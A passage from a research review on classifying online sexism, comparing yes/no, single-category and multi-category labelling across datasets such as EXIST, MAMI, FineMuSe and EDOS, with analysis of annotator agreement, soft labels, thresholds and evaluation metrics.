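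This tendency to name too many categories also makes the results broken down by number of categories harder to interpret. The table shows the best models' scores, each from a single run. F1 per account compares the predicted set with the correct one. If the correct set is 11100 and the predicted set is 11000, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. An exact match requires the two sets to be identical.

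| Categories in the account | F1 per account, 14-category task (Parikh and colleagues) | F1 per account, 23-category task (Abburi and colleagues) | Exact matches, 23-category task (Abburi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.688 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.727 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.740 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.743 | 0.767 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.739 | 0.776 | 12% |

Parikh and colleagues conclude that their approach works better on accounts with several categories because F1 is higher there, but that could simply reflect the larger number of labels. One wrong extra category lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 when the account has a single category, and only to 0.89 when it has four. Exact matches instead fall from about a third of accounts with one category to a tenth of those with four, and the model usually finds only part of a combination.

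### Going back to 23 categories

For their experiments, Parikh and colleagues merged every category with fewer than 400 accounts into another, which left 14 categories. For example, they combined victim blaming with moral policing and tone policing, so the model could no longer distinguish them. They moved gaslighting, mansplaining, religion-based sexism and physical violence into "Other".

Abburi and colleagues returned to all 23 categories. The 2019 model scored a macro-F1 of 0.546 on this task, down from 0.684 with 14 categories. Much of the drop probably comes from the rarest categories, since gaslighting has only about ten training accounts but counts as much toward macro-F1 as sexual harassment.

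They tried to make up for the shortage with 70,000 unlabelled accounts from the same website. Since nobody had labelled these accounts, the researchers set up three extra tasks whose answers a program could generate:

- estimating how far an account deals with each of ten automatically generated topics
- predicting which cluster of similar accounts it belongs to
- telling accounts of sexism from ordinary blog posts

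Training on the topic and blog-post tasks alongside the main one raised macro-F1 to 0.565, and adding only the blog-post task raised it to 0.559. A yes/no task seems to have helped a little with the categories here, whereas adding category tasks in EDOS did little for the yes/no decision.

Abburi and colleagues also added a loss based on how often categories occur together. Suppose 100 accounts contain threats, 1,000 contain harassment and 40 contain both. The chance of harassment given a threat is 40/100, or 0.4, while the chance of a threat given harassment is 40/1,000, or 0.04. The new loss penalises a model when its probabilities imply different figures from those in the training data. Together with the two extra tasks, it raised macro-F1 to 0.573, recovering 0.027 of the 0.138 lost by splitting the categories again.

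The combined model matched the whole set of categories for 28.1% of accounts. Logistic regression on word counts did slightly better, at 28.7%, but its macro-F1 was only 0.188. A model can match many sets exactly by predicting the most common ones and still be nearly useless for rare categories.

### Overlap and disagreement in EXIST

Accounts of sexism give a full description of an incident, whereas tweets are often a single remark. EXIST's category task asks for one or more of five categories for each sexist tweet. Plaza and colleagues define them as follows:

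- **Ideological and inequality:** discrediting feminism, denying inequality or presenting men as the victims of gender-based oppression
- **Stereotyping and dominance:** suggesting that women suit or don't suit certain tasks, or are inferior to men
- **Objectification:** presenting women as objects, or describing physical qualities they must have
- **Sexual violence:** sexual suggestions, requests or harassment
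- **Misogyny and non-sexual violence:** expressing hatred of women or violence towards them

Their example for the first category calls feminism a war on men and on "female nature". It arguably also fits stereotyping, since it assumes all women share one nature. Annotators would probably label the "pleasing to the eye" remark only as objectification, though they might add sexual violence if they saw it as harassment. EXIST has no category for the workplace.

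Christodoulou (2025), in *NLPDame at EXIST*, counted the labels in the training tweets after removing duplicates and tweets without labels. The 2,683 sexist tweets had 5,170 category labels, or about 1.9 each, assuming no tweet labelled "not sexist" also had a category. This average is close to the figure for the Everyday Sexism accounts, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing.

Six people annotate each EXIST tweet, and a category becomes part of the gold label if more than one of them chose it. In one tweet, a shop worker quotes a customer who assumed she had plenty of time to go and spend his coins, "just like any other woman". All six annotators called the tweet sexist. Their categories were:

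| Annotator | Categories chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | stereotyping, objectification |
| 2 | stereotyping |
| 3 | objectification |
| 4 | ideological |
| 5 | stereotyping, misogyny and non-sexual violence |
| 6 | objectification |

Under the rule, the gold labels are stereotyping and objectification, with three votes each. Only one annotator chose both. The others who voted for either category chose just one of the two, so the pair of labels mostly reflects a disagreement about what kind of sexism this was. A count of how often stereotyping and objectification occur together would still include this tweet.

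The soft label also doesn't distinguish overlap between categories from disagreement between annotators. It gives 0.5 to stereotyping, 0.5 to objectification and 0.17 to each of the other two chosen categories. The total exceeds 1 because annotators can choose several categories. But the two values of 0.5 would be the same if three annotators had chosen both categories and nobody else had chosen either. To make the distinction, a researcher needs each annotator's own set of categories, which EXIST provides.

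### Thresholds and contradictory verdicts

The threshold for keeping a category doesn't have to be 0.5. Christodoulou tried values from 0.1 to 0.95 on EXIST tweets and got the best results by setting a separate threshold for each category. This comparison is biased towards separate thresholds because it used the same development tweets to choose the thresholds and to score them. Still, it's plausible that a rare category needs a lower threshold than a common one.

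Separate outputs can also contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a tweet a probability of 0.9 of being sexist, and gives the five categories 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the model labels the tweet sexist but assigns it no category. The probabilities are still compatible. If the categories were independent, the chance that at least one applied would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.83.

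If a system treats an empty set of categories as "not sexist", it will miss posts that it had good reason to flag. Christodoulou combined 13 sets of predictions by vote, keeping a category if at least seven sets included it and labelling the tweet "not sexist" if no category got seven votes. All 13 sets could therefore agree that a tweet was sexist but split six, four and three over its category, and the tweet would be labelled "not sexist". How often this happened is unknown, but in such cases the finer labels would make the detector miss posts that a simple yes/no vote would catch.

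Another rule is to keep the "yes" and add the most probable category. This catches the post, but its type is a guess. Parikh and colleagues tried something similar with a softmax, sorting the probabilities and keeping every category above the largest gap, so 0.34, 0.30, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.04 would give the first three. This always produces at least one category, which suited their data because every account was sexist, but it did worse than the sigmoid. A third option is to output "sexist, type unclear", which avoids both missing the post and guessing its type.

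Gold labels can have the same problem. In EXIST, a tweet counts as sexist if more than three annotators say it is. If four annotators say yes and each chooses a different category, no category gets the two votes it needs. Plaza and colleagues exclude tweets without a gold label from the standard scoring, so systems aren't scored on some of the tweets that people find hardest to categorise.

### Memes that combine several types

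Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, describe MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification), a contest on misogynous memes. Crowdworkers labelled 15,000 memes, of which the organisers released 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Half of each set was misogynous. These memes could have any of four types:

- shaming, which insults women for their bodies or behaviour
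- stereotype
- objectification
- violence, which includes calls for it

One training meme has the caption "SANDWICH!!!!!! don't make me tell you twice woman." Its labels are stereotype, objectification and violence.

Misogynous memes averaged 1.4 types each in the training set but 2.0 in the test set. The share labelled as objectification rose from 44% to 70%. A system that had learned how common each type was in the training set would therefore assign too few types to the test memes.

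The errors fit this explanation, although the organisers describe them differently. At least three-quarters of the 41 teams got the objectification label wrong on 146 of the 1,000 test memes. Fersini and colleagues write that these were mostly false alarms, with a rate of 35.92% for false alarms and 3.22% for misses. But the figures add up to 146 only if the two rates are swapped, since 35.92% of the 348 objectifying memes is 125 and 3.22% of the remaining 652 is 21. Most teams therefore apparently missed more than a third of the objectifying memes. The figures for stereotypes also add up only if the rates are swapped.

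On the yes/no task, the systems rarely missed misogyny. Only 12 of the 500 misogynous memes were misclassified by at least three-quarters of the 65 teams, compared with 109 of the 500 harmless ones. Many teams could therefore tell that a meme was misogynous without recognising that it objectified women. In this contest, the main fault of the yes/no systems was flagging harmless memes, and the serious misses occurred in identifying the type of misogyny.

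Five of those 12 memes involve sexual objectification that depends on connecting the text with the picture. In one, the words and the object shown are both innocent, and only the object's shape gives the words a sexual meaning. Six of the 65 teams got that meme right.

### FineMuSe and objectification that nobody mentions

Videos make such connections harder, because the speech, sound and images can each carry a different message. FineMuSe has 367 videos from TikTok, 33 from BitChute and 428 from YouTube Shorts. De Grazia and colleagues use a taxonomy with three levels. Annotators first decide whether a video is sexist, and the two answers exclude each other. For a sexist video, they then choose one or more of four types:

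- stereotypes
- denial of inequality and rejection of feminism
- discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity
- objectification

The second level also has the labels for counter-speech and reported sexism described earlier, and the third marks irony and humour. Each of two three-person teams labelled half of the videos, and a label counts if at least two of the team's three members chose it.

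De Grazia and colleagues then tested language models without training them on the dataset. Some models received only the transcript, while others also received two to ten still images from each video. One version of Gemini processed the video directly. Part 1 contains the TikTok and BitChute videos, and part 2 contains the YouTube Shorts.

| Model and input | Yes/no accuracy, part 1 | Yes/no accuracy, part 2 | Macro-F1 on types, part 1 | Macro-F1 on types, part 2 |
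|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, transcript | 83.3% | 75.1% | 39.8 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o, transcript | 78.0% | 76.9% | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o, with images | 79.5% | 78.1% | 65.3 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transcript | 85.0% | 80.8% | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with images | 85.8% | 83.6% | 67.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, transcript | 72.5% | 72.4% | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with images | 71.0% | 71.3% | 58.7 | 64.6 |
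| Gemini 2.0 Flash, video | 68.3% | 72.7% | 47.2 | 54.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with images did best on both tasks. The images added only 1 to 3 points to its yes/no accuracy but 16 to 21 points to its score for identifying types of sexism. The transcript was usually enough to tell that a video was sexist, but not in which ways.

A model that does well on the yes/no task can still be poor at identifying types. Llama-3-70B came close to Claude on the yes/no task in part 1, but it scored only 39.8 on types, where random guessing would have scored 31.7. The much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 47.6. De Grazia and colleagues write that larger models consistently do better, but that isn't true of this pair.

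The opposite happened with Gemini. In part 2, the version with images failed to recognise about a third of the sexist videos, so it gave them no types. On the videos it did recognise, its macro-F1 was 79.3, higher than Claude's 76.3. Those videos may have been easier, but much of Gemini's low overall score on types came from failing to detect sexist videos rather than from categorising them wrongly.

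Objectification was the hardest type to detect. Most models had an F1 below 30 on it in part 1, and only a few reached about 50 in part 2. In one video, a voice advises viewers to call everyone by name, speak only when necessary and master a "cold and calculating gaze", while the images show a hypersexualised female body. Claude detected the spoken stereotype about how men should behave but missed the objectification on screen. It made the same mistake on a video about how to be funny and attractive, which also combined a spoken stereotype with objectifying images.

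De Grazia and colleagues attribute the low scores to the scarcity of objectification in the dataset, which may reflect platforms' rules on nudity. Scarcity can't fully explain the scores, because the models weren't trained on the dataset, but it does make them less reliable, since a few videos can change them a lot. A handful of still images may also miss the relevant moment in a video, and the annotators agreed least on objectification.

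A yes/no label would hide this weakness because Claude can correctly answer "yes" from the stereotype alone, even though it overlooked the objectification on screen. The weakness would matter in a video with the same images but harmless speech, where objectification would be the only sexism.

The companies behind Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini have all released newer models since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

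### What a set of categories leaves out

A set of labels has no order, so it doesn't show which category dominates the post. A long rant about women's intelligence that ends with a vague threat could have the same two labels as a detailed threat that includes one stereotype. The model's probabilities don't show this either, because a model can assign a high probability to a threat that is only a small part of the post.

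Annotators could fix this with fairly little extra work by marking one of their chosen categories as the main one. Researchers could then also convert the dataset to a multi-class one without a precedence rule. Annotators would still have to decide what "main" means, as with the "dominant behavior" in *ALTO*, but the dataset would keep the other categories even if they decided poorly.

These schemes also don't record severity. The "threats" category of Parikh and colleagues includes stalking, rape threats and jokes about violence, and EXIST's sexual violence category ranges from a suggestive remark to rape. A severity rating would separate these, but if a post contained both a stereotype and a threat, a single rating for the whole post wouldn't show which was severe. Rating each category separately would, but with five categories and a scale from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe), there are 4⁵ = 1,024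 possible answers instead of 2⁵ = 32, and many would have no training examples. Annotators would also have to judge severity without seeing a post's effect on the recipient.

A set of labels also doesn't show which passage each category comes from. Parikh and colleagues partly solved this problem by having annotators first pick out the passages of each website entry that described separate incidents, then label each passage on its own. This keeps two incidents in one entry from looking like one incident with two kinds of sexism. But each label still applies to a whole passage.

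FineMuSe's annotators also marked the segment of text, audio or video to which each label applied. A moderator can use these spans to go straight to a threat in a long video, and a researcher can see whether two types occur together or minutes apart. The spans would also help diagnose the objectification errors by showing whether the still images included the relevant moment. De Grazia and colleagues scored the models only on labels for whole videos, so their results don't show whether a model can find the right segment.

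Even spans and ratings don't record how the forms of sexism combine. The sandwich meme's labels include stereotype and violence, and the two are connected because the threat is meant to make the woman prepare the food, as the stereotype expects. A meme that mocked women drivers in one panel and joked about hitting an ex-girlfriend in the next could have the same two labels with no connection between them. On Manne's account this difference matters, because the sandwich threat enforces a patriarchal norm. To record it, annotators would need a label for the relation between two categories, such as "threat enforces stereotype", or a sentence of explanation.

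## How far annotators agree as categories multiply

Defenders of yes/no labels argue that finer categories reduce reliability, because people who agree that a post is sexist may still disagree about its type. The fairest test compares agreement on whether posts are sexist with agreement on their type, using the same posts from one dataset.

### Yes/no and category agreement in the same data

*Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification* (2022) reports that agreement between annotators of the MAMI contest memes had a kappa of 0.58 for whether a meme was misogynous and 0.34 for the types of misogyny. Agreement on the English Evalita tweets dropped similarly, from 0.81 to 0.45.

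For the FineMuSe videos, De Grazia and colleagues give a separate kappa for each type and each team of three annotators. These are the figures for annotators who saw the full video:

| Question | Part 1, team 1 | Part 1, team 2 | Part 2, team 1 | Part 2, team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Denial of inequality | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
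| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Objectification | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Both teams agreed less on every type than on the yes/no question, but the size of the drop varied widely. In part 2, team 1's agreement on discrimination was only 0.08 lower than on the yes/no question, while in part 1, team 2 agreed on objectification no more than expected by chance.

Annotators can also agree more on a single category than on the yes/no question. In *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*, Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had six trained annotators label 6,383 Reddit posts and comments. Kappa was 0.48 for whether an entry was misogynistic. For the types of misogyny, kappa was 0.56 for misogynistic pejoratives, 0.36 for derogation, 0.21 for harmful or disrespectful treatment and 0.15 for personal attacks. An annotator can point to a slur, whereas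 the yes/no question also covers belittling remarks that contain no slur.

Kappa can be higher with more categories than with fewer. Merging categories never lowers raw agreement, since two annotators who chose the same category still match afterwards, but it also raises chance agreement, so kappa can rise or fall. Suppose two annotators each call 50 of 100 posts sexist, and each labels half of those as insults and half as stereotypes. If they pick the same 50 posts but choose the type at random, kappa is 1 for yes/no and 0.60 for the three classes (insult, stereotype, not sexist). If they share only 40 of the 50 but always agree on the type of those 40, kappa is 0.60 for yes/no and 0.68 for the three classes.

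Annotators sometimes disagree mainly about the coarse question. In *Annotating Online Misogyny*, a study of Danish social media posts, Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski (2021) report that most disagreements were about whether a post was abusive at all. Their final kappas were 0.58 for whether a post was abusive, 0.54 for the target of the abuse and 0.54 for whether it was misogynistic, so agreement fell little at the finer levels.

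Measured agreement also depends on whether the categories are treated as ordered. *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022) had eight annotators, seven of them experienced moderators, rate comments from 0 (no misogyny) to 4 (extreme). Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa, was 0.36 with the five levels treated as unrelated categories and 0.60 with the ratings reduced to yes/no. It was 0.64 with all five levels treated as ordered, so that "mild" against "present" counted as a smaller disagreement than "mild" against "extreme". Much of the apparent loss of agreement on the five-level scale therefore came from annotators choosing nearby levels.

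### Why kappas from different datasets can't be ranked

Parikh and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.584 over their 23 categories, slightly above the yes/no kappa for MAMI and well above the one Guest and colleagues report. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that annotators agree more easily on 23 categories than on two.

But the tasks were very different. Most of the ten annotators whom Parikh and colleagues recruited had formally studied gender or sexuality, while crowdworkers labelled the memes. The accounts were also written by people describing sexism they had experienced or seen, which probably makes its type easier to identify than in a meme. And because every account described sexism, there is no yes/no kappa for the same data, so the 0.584 can't show whether using finer categories lowered agreement.

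The kappa also measures agreement before Parikh and colleagues dealt with conflicting labels, so the final labels are probably more consistent than it suggests.

Sampling also affects kappa. *MISO-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese corpus, reports a kappa of 0.788 on whether a text is misogynistic, from an observed agreement of 89.5% and a chance agreement of 50.3%. Chance agreement is that low because the corpus was designed to contain many misogynistic texts. If only 10% of the labels had been "yes", chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.41. Observed agreement would probably be higher in such a sample, since more of its texts would be plainly harmless, but measuring the increase would require labelling one. *MISO-BR* therefore warns against comparing its kappa with those of corpora sampled differently.

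### When a category is rare

The same arithmetic affects categories within a dataset. The table shows four invented categories that two annotators applied to 200 videos. For each category, they disagree on ten videos, and each annotator alone flags five of them.

| Flagged by both | Flagged by one | Flagged by neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 10 | 185 | 95% | 0.47 |
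| 1 | 10 | 189 | 95% | 0.14 |
| 0 | 10 | 190 | 95% | −0.03 |

Raw agreement is the same in every row, but kappa falls from 0.90 to just below zero. When a category is rare, a single video can change kappa a lot. The last two rows differ by one video that both annotators flagged, and their kappa values differ by 0.17.

Objectification is scarce in FineMuSe, so its kappa of −0.01 doesn't show that annotators can't recognise it. The same caution applies to irony, where kappas range from −0.01 to 0.37. De Grazia and colleagues say agreement on irony and humour is low because both are subjective, but each part of the dataset has only five videos labelled as sexist irony.

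A low kappa on a rare category can also reflect real disagreement. In the last row of the table, the annotators never flagged the same video, so their labels give a detector no agreed example of the category to learn from. For rare categories, researchers should therefore publish kappa alongside the number of items the annotators flagged in common.

### Unclear definitions, missing context and differing values

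A low kappa doesn't show why annotators disagree. They may interpret a definition differently, lack information about the post, or understand both the definition and the post but still disagree about what is sexist.

An unclear definition can lead annotators to misapply a label, as happened with counter-speech. Guest and colleagues' trained annotators originally applied this label 188 times, but only ten of those labels remained after their review meetings. One annotator had applied 39% of the original labels. The group took several weeks to separate posts that were merely favourable to women from posts that answered earlier misogyny.

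Closely related categories create similar problems. In *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022), two annotators chose from eleven classes when labelling tweets. One had helped devise the classes, and the other was new to the topic. The paper describes their agreement as acceptable when it compares only the broader groups of explicit misogyny, implicit misogyny and other tweets.

Missing context lowers agreement even on yes/no questions. In the earlier MuSeD dataset, De Grazia and colleagues had annotators judge the transcript of each video and later the full video. Kappa rose from 0.72 to 0.83 in one team and from 0.72 to 0.85 in the other. Some of that rise may come from practice, since each team had already judged the transcripts. Annotators also called more of the 33 BitChute videos sexist after seeing the full video, 31 (94%) compared with 29 (88%) from the transcript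 alone.

More context didn't consistently help annotators agree on the types of sexism. In part 1 of FineMuSe, seeing the video raised one team's kappa for stereotypes from 0.51 to 0.64 and lowered the other's from 0.61 to 0.52. Images may help annotators decide whether a video is sexist while giving them more possible types to disagree about.

Zeinert and colleagues list posts that their annotators found hard to label, many of which also lacked context. The hard posts include jokes, hashtags, references to political events and quotations posted without comment. The team labelled such quotations "not abusive" because the motive for reposting them was unclear. This rule makes the labels consistent, but the motive remains unknown.

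Differences in values are harder to identify. *Let-Mi*, the Levantine Arabic dataset, had two female annotators and one male. The women's kappa with each other was 0.86, while their kappas with the man were 0.82 and 0.81. The paper attributes some of the disagreements to gender and says that the women were more sensitive to violent threats. With only one man, though, the effect of gender can't be separated from his personal habits as an annotator.

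Researchers could diagnose disagreements better if they knew why each annotator had chosen a label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing it with the label. If two annotators relied on different guidelines for the same post, the team would know to check how those guidelines are worded.

### Guidelines that impose one reading and guidelines that invite many

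Whether disagreement is a fault depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, every annotator is meant to apply one stated view, such as a platform's content policy. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, which makes the dataset a kind of opinion survey.

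They tested the difference by having 60 people, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

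The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. Detailed guidelines raised kappa by about 0.6, more than twice the gap in MAMI between the yes/no question and the types. All three groups answered a yes/no question, so having few categories doesn't guarantee agreement. But the experiment was about hate speech in general and didn't test how much detailed guidelines would help with a long list of categories.

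High agreement doesn't show that the guidelines are right. If the guidelines left out benevolent sexism, annotators could agree perfectly that "pleasing to the eye" was harmless. However, Röttger and colleagues consider it an advantage that prescriptive guidelines state the chosen view openly, so that others can challenge it.

Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules need revising. Under descriptive ones, it could be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the labels alone don't show which. Descriptive datasets also need many annotators to represent a population, dozens or even hundreds per post according to Röttger and colleagues, and most datasets have far fewer.

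### What training and discussion can fix

Zeinert and colleagues recruited annotators with different backgrounds and had them label about 150 posts each before a first group discussion. Annotators then met weekly with a facilitator to discuss disputed posts, and the team added the decisions to the guidelines. The average overlap between annotators' labels rose from 0.40 to 0.71 over the project, though it dipped when the team moved to longer Reddit posts.

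The rise in agreement isn't a clean measure of what discussion achieved, because there was no comparison group, the overlap figure isn't corrected for chance, and the team went from comparing three annotators per post to comparing two. Annotators resolved about 75% of the disputes by individually revising their own labels, and the other 25% through discussion. This suggests that many of the disagreements were probably slips or misreadings rather than firm differences of opinion.

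Guest and colleagues discussed every disagreement until the annotators reached a consensus. Two or three people labelled each entry, and the team accepted a label without discussion only if the annotations matched completely, including the highlighted passage. The reported kappas measure agreement before these discussions, so they probably understate the quality of the final labels. But the annotators may sometimes have agreed out of deference to the facilitator, who had developed the taxonomy.

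*BiaSWE* used a lighter version for its Swedish texts, with one workshop on disagreements after each expert had labelled up to 50 examples. Its experts thought the severity of misogyny depends on individual perception, which a workshop may clarify but is unlikely to change.

### Annotators' attitudes and their labels

*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* had 43 crowdworkers relabel 1,200 texts from EDOS and 400 from the dataset by Guest and colleagues. Each text received up to 23 labels. The crowdworkers had the relevant parts of the original guidelines, but their alpha was 0.02, barely above chance. Guest and colleagues had reached 0.49 with trained annotators on their full dataset, so written guidelines alone don't seem to be enough to produce agreement.

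The crowdworkers also answered questionnaires on authoritarianism, support for hierarchies between social groups (social dominance) and hostile neosexism. A statistical model compared people who scored high on each attitude with those who scored in the middle.

- High authoritarianism went with more "sexist" labels (estimate 2.61).
- High social dominance went with fewer (−1.71).
- High neosexism also went with fewer (−1.54).

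If the model is a logistic regression, as is usual for yes/no answers, a coefficient of 2.61 means that the odds of a "sexist" label were about 14 times as high. But the sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 89 times. People with very high authoritarianism scores showed no significant effect, which is odd if authoritarianism drives the labels. Men gave more "sexist" labels than women, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the testing of several factors.

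The neosexism result fits the theory best, since people who believe women already have equality have less reason to see a denial of discrimination as sexist. It also suggests that hiring equal numbers of men and women doesn't ensure balanced views. Still, an alpha of 0.02 could also reflect careless answers, although the study accepted only workers with at least 500 completed tasks and a 98% approval rating.

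### What a single gold label discards

Gold labels hide disagreement in all three framings. In a binary dataset, a post that four of six annotators called sexist gets the same "yes" as a post that all six called sexist. A multi-class label also hides which other categories received votes. A multi-label annotation can keep several categories, but it drops those with too few votes and doesn't show how much support the rest had.

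The labels EXIST assigns to tweets depend on its voting thresholds, which differ by task. With six annotators per tweet, Plaza and colleagues require more than three votes for a yes/no answer, more than two for an intention and more than one for a category. If no answer meets the threshold, they drop the tweet from that task's standard scoring.

Suppose six people label the woman's report of the "pleasing to the eye" remark as follows. The votes are invented.

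| Task | Votes | Gold label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | yes 5, no 1 | yes | yes 0.83, no 0.17 |
| Intention | reported 2, judgemental 2, direct 1, not sexist 1 | none, so dropped | 0.33, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17 |
| Categories | objectification 4, sexual violence 2, stereotyping 1, not sexist 1 | objectification and sexual violence | 0.67, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17 |

The tweet counts towards a system's score on two tasks but not on the third. Its gold categories include sexual violence, although only two of the six annotators chose it. Requiring only two votes keeps minority readings that a majority rule would discard, but a mistake shared by two annotators can also end up in the gold label.

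The thresholds don't settle every case. If three annotators choose "reported" and three choose "judgemental", both labels pass the threshold even though the task allows only one. On the yes/no question, a tweet with a three-three split is always removed.

*MISO-BR* argues against the stricter rule of requiring unanimity, because the "yes" class would then consist mostly of explicit misogyny and models would learn to recognise only that. The rule for combining votes could therefore make a detector miss subtle sexism, whether the detector used yes/no labels or categories.

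The gold label also depends partly on which annotators happen to be chosen. If 70% of all potential annotators would call a tweet sexist, six drawn at random would produce a gold "yes" 74% of the time, a tie 19% and a gold "no" 7%.

### Soft labels and the objection to them

Soft labels keep the shares in the table's last column instead of selecting a single answer. The shares add up to 1 for yes/no and intention, but to about 1.33 for categories, because two of the people who chose objectification also chose sexual violence.

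A model can learn from these shares directly. Magnossão de Paula, Rizzi and colleagues (2023), in *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023*, trained two language models on soft labels and averaged their predictions. In one version, they also rounded each prediction to the nearest set of shares the annotators could produce, so with six annotators a predicted 0.45 for "yes" might become 0.5. Their system came first in the category task when the organisers scored it against soft labels.

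Soft labels are crude when there are few annotators. Pairs of students, one man and one woman, labelled EXIST's TikTok videos, so the share of annotators choosing "sexist" can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A share of 0.5 could reflect a hard case or one person's mistake.

A more basic objection is that some disagreements shouldn't count as valid differences of opinion. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that whether a remark offends someone is subjective, but whether it is sexist depends on a society's norms and stereotypes. An annotator who finds "women need to be protected" inoffensive hasn't shown that the statement isn't sexist. If half the annotators hold neosexist beliefs, a soft label of 0.5 may record their prejudice as uncertainty about the post.

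The objection applies to gold labels too. When most annotators share a prejudice, a majority vote writes it into the gold label, while a soft label at least preserves the minority's votes. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that a minority may be right, particularly if its members have experienced that kind of abuse. They recommend recruiting annotators with such experience, involving experts such as feminist scholars, and labelling offence separately from sexism.

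Cercas Curry and colleagues also suggest asking annotators whether a post refers to stereotypes about a group. That question is narrower than "is this sexist?", but annotators would also answer "yes" when a woman quotes a stereotype to condemn it. They acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy and that it may be impossible to write a complete set of rules.

Publishing each annotator's labels lets later researchers choose whose votes to count. EXIST publishes these labels for its tweets, along with each annotator's gender and one of three age bands. A researcher can check whether a three-three split is between men and women, but not whether it is between people with high and low neosexism scores, because the dataset doesn't record attitudes.

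## Comparing scores across the three framings

Systems almost always score lower on categories of sexism than on the yes/no question. In EDOS, the best macro-F1 in 2023 fell from 0.87 for yes/no to 0.73 for four categories and 0.56 for 11 kinds. Part of this drop comes from how the scores are calculated, and part from how the test posts were chosen.

### Chance levels and test posts

A program that guesses at random gets a lower macro-F1 when it has more labels to choose from. If it picks each of *K* labels equally often, its recall for each class is 1/*K* and its precision is *p*, the share of posts in that class, so its F1 for the class is about 2*p* / (*Kp* + 1).

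With EDOS's class sizes, random guessing would score about 0.46 on the yes/no task, 0.22 on the four categories and 0.08 on the 11 kinds. Correcting the best scores for chance with the kappa formula gives 0.76, 0.65 and 0.52. The drop from the first task to the last is still large, but about a quarter smaller than in the uncorrected scores.

The correction doesn't account for the difference in test posts. EDOS tests categories only on posts known to be sexist, so a category system's score can't fall because it labeled a non-sexist post as sexist.

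EXIST uses the same posts for all its tasks but drops those on which too few annotators agreed, and the number dropped varies by task. Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) give the counts for the newest training data. Of 3,984 memes, 3,370 have a gold yes/no label, 3,149 have a gold intention and 3,357 have gold categories. Of 2,524 videos, 2,508 have a gold yes/no label, 2,466 have a gold intention and 2,279 have gold categories. A similar rule applies to the test data, so each task leaves out a different group of hard cases.

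### Errors that carry over

In practice, a system has to find a sexist post before it can classify it by type. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are sexist. A detector finds 80% of them, or 160, and a second model assigns the right type to 70% of those, or 112. This means 56% of the sexist posts end up with the right type, although neither model scored below 70%.

False alarms add more errors. If the detector also flags 40 harmless posts, the second model will give each of them a type, because "not sexist" isn't among its options. The system then assigns types to 200 posts and gets 112 right.

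Multiplying 80% by 70% gives the share of sexist posts that are both detected and correctly categorised only if the 70% refers to posts that the detector found. EDOS measures categorisation on all sexist posts, including those that a detector would miss. If a model correctly categorises 140 of 200 sexist posts and the detector finds 160, the overlap could be anything from 100 to 140 posts, or 50% to 70%. It is probably higher than the 56% that multiplication gives, since posts that are hard to detect are likely to be hard to categorise too. Researchers can't calculate the overlap from two separately published scores, so they need to run detection and categorisation in sequence and score the final output.

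Even when a system passes on probabilities instead of firm decisions, an early mistake still limits later predictions. Chaviaras and colleagues predict how likely a meme is to be sexist, then cap the probability of every category at that figure. The cap prevents contradictions such as labelling a meme harmless but also objectifying, but one low estimate can rule out every category. Their model gave a probability of only 0.126 to a meme that likens somebody's stepmother to a sacred cow, so no category could reach the 0.33 the system needs to assign one.

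The thresholds can still produce contradictions, because a "yes" for sexism needs a score above 0.5. A meme that scores 0.45 for sexism and 0.40 for objectification would get "no" in the binary task and "objectification" in the category task.

### What macro-F1 counts as an error

A model can mislabel an objectifying post as a stereotype or as not sexist. A platform that hides all sexist posts would still hide the post after the first error, but not after the second. Macro-F1 counts the two errors alike, since each adds one false negative for objectification and one false positive for another class. Plaza and colleagues give this as their reason for not ranking systems by F1.

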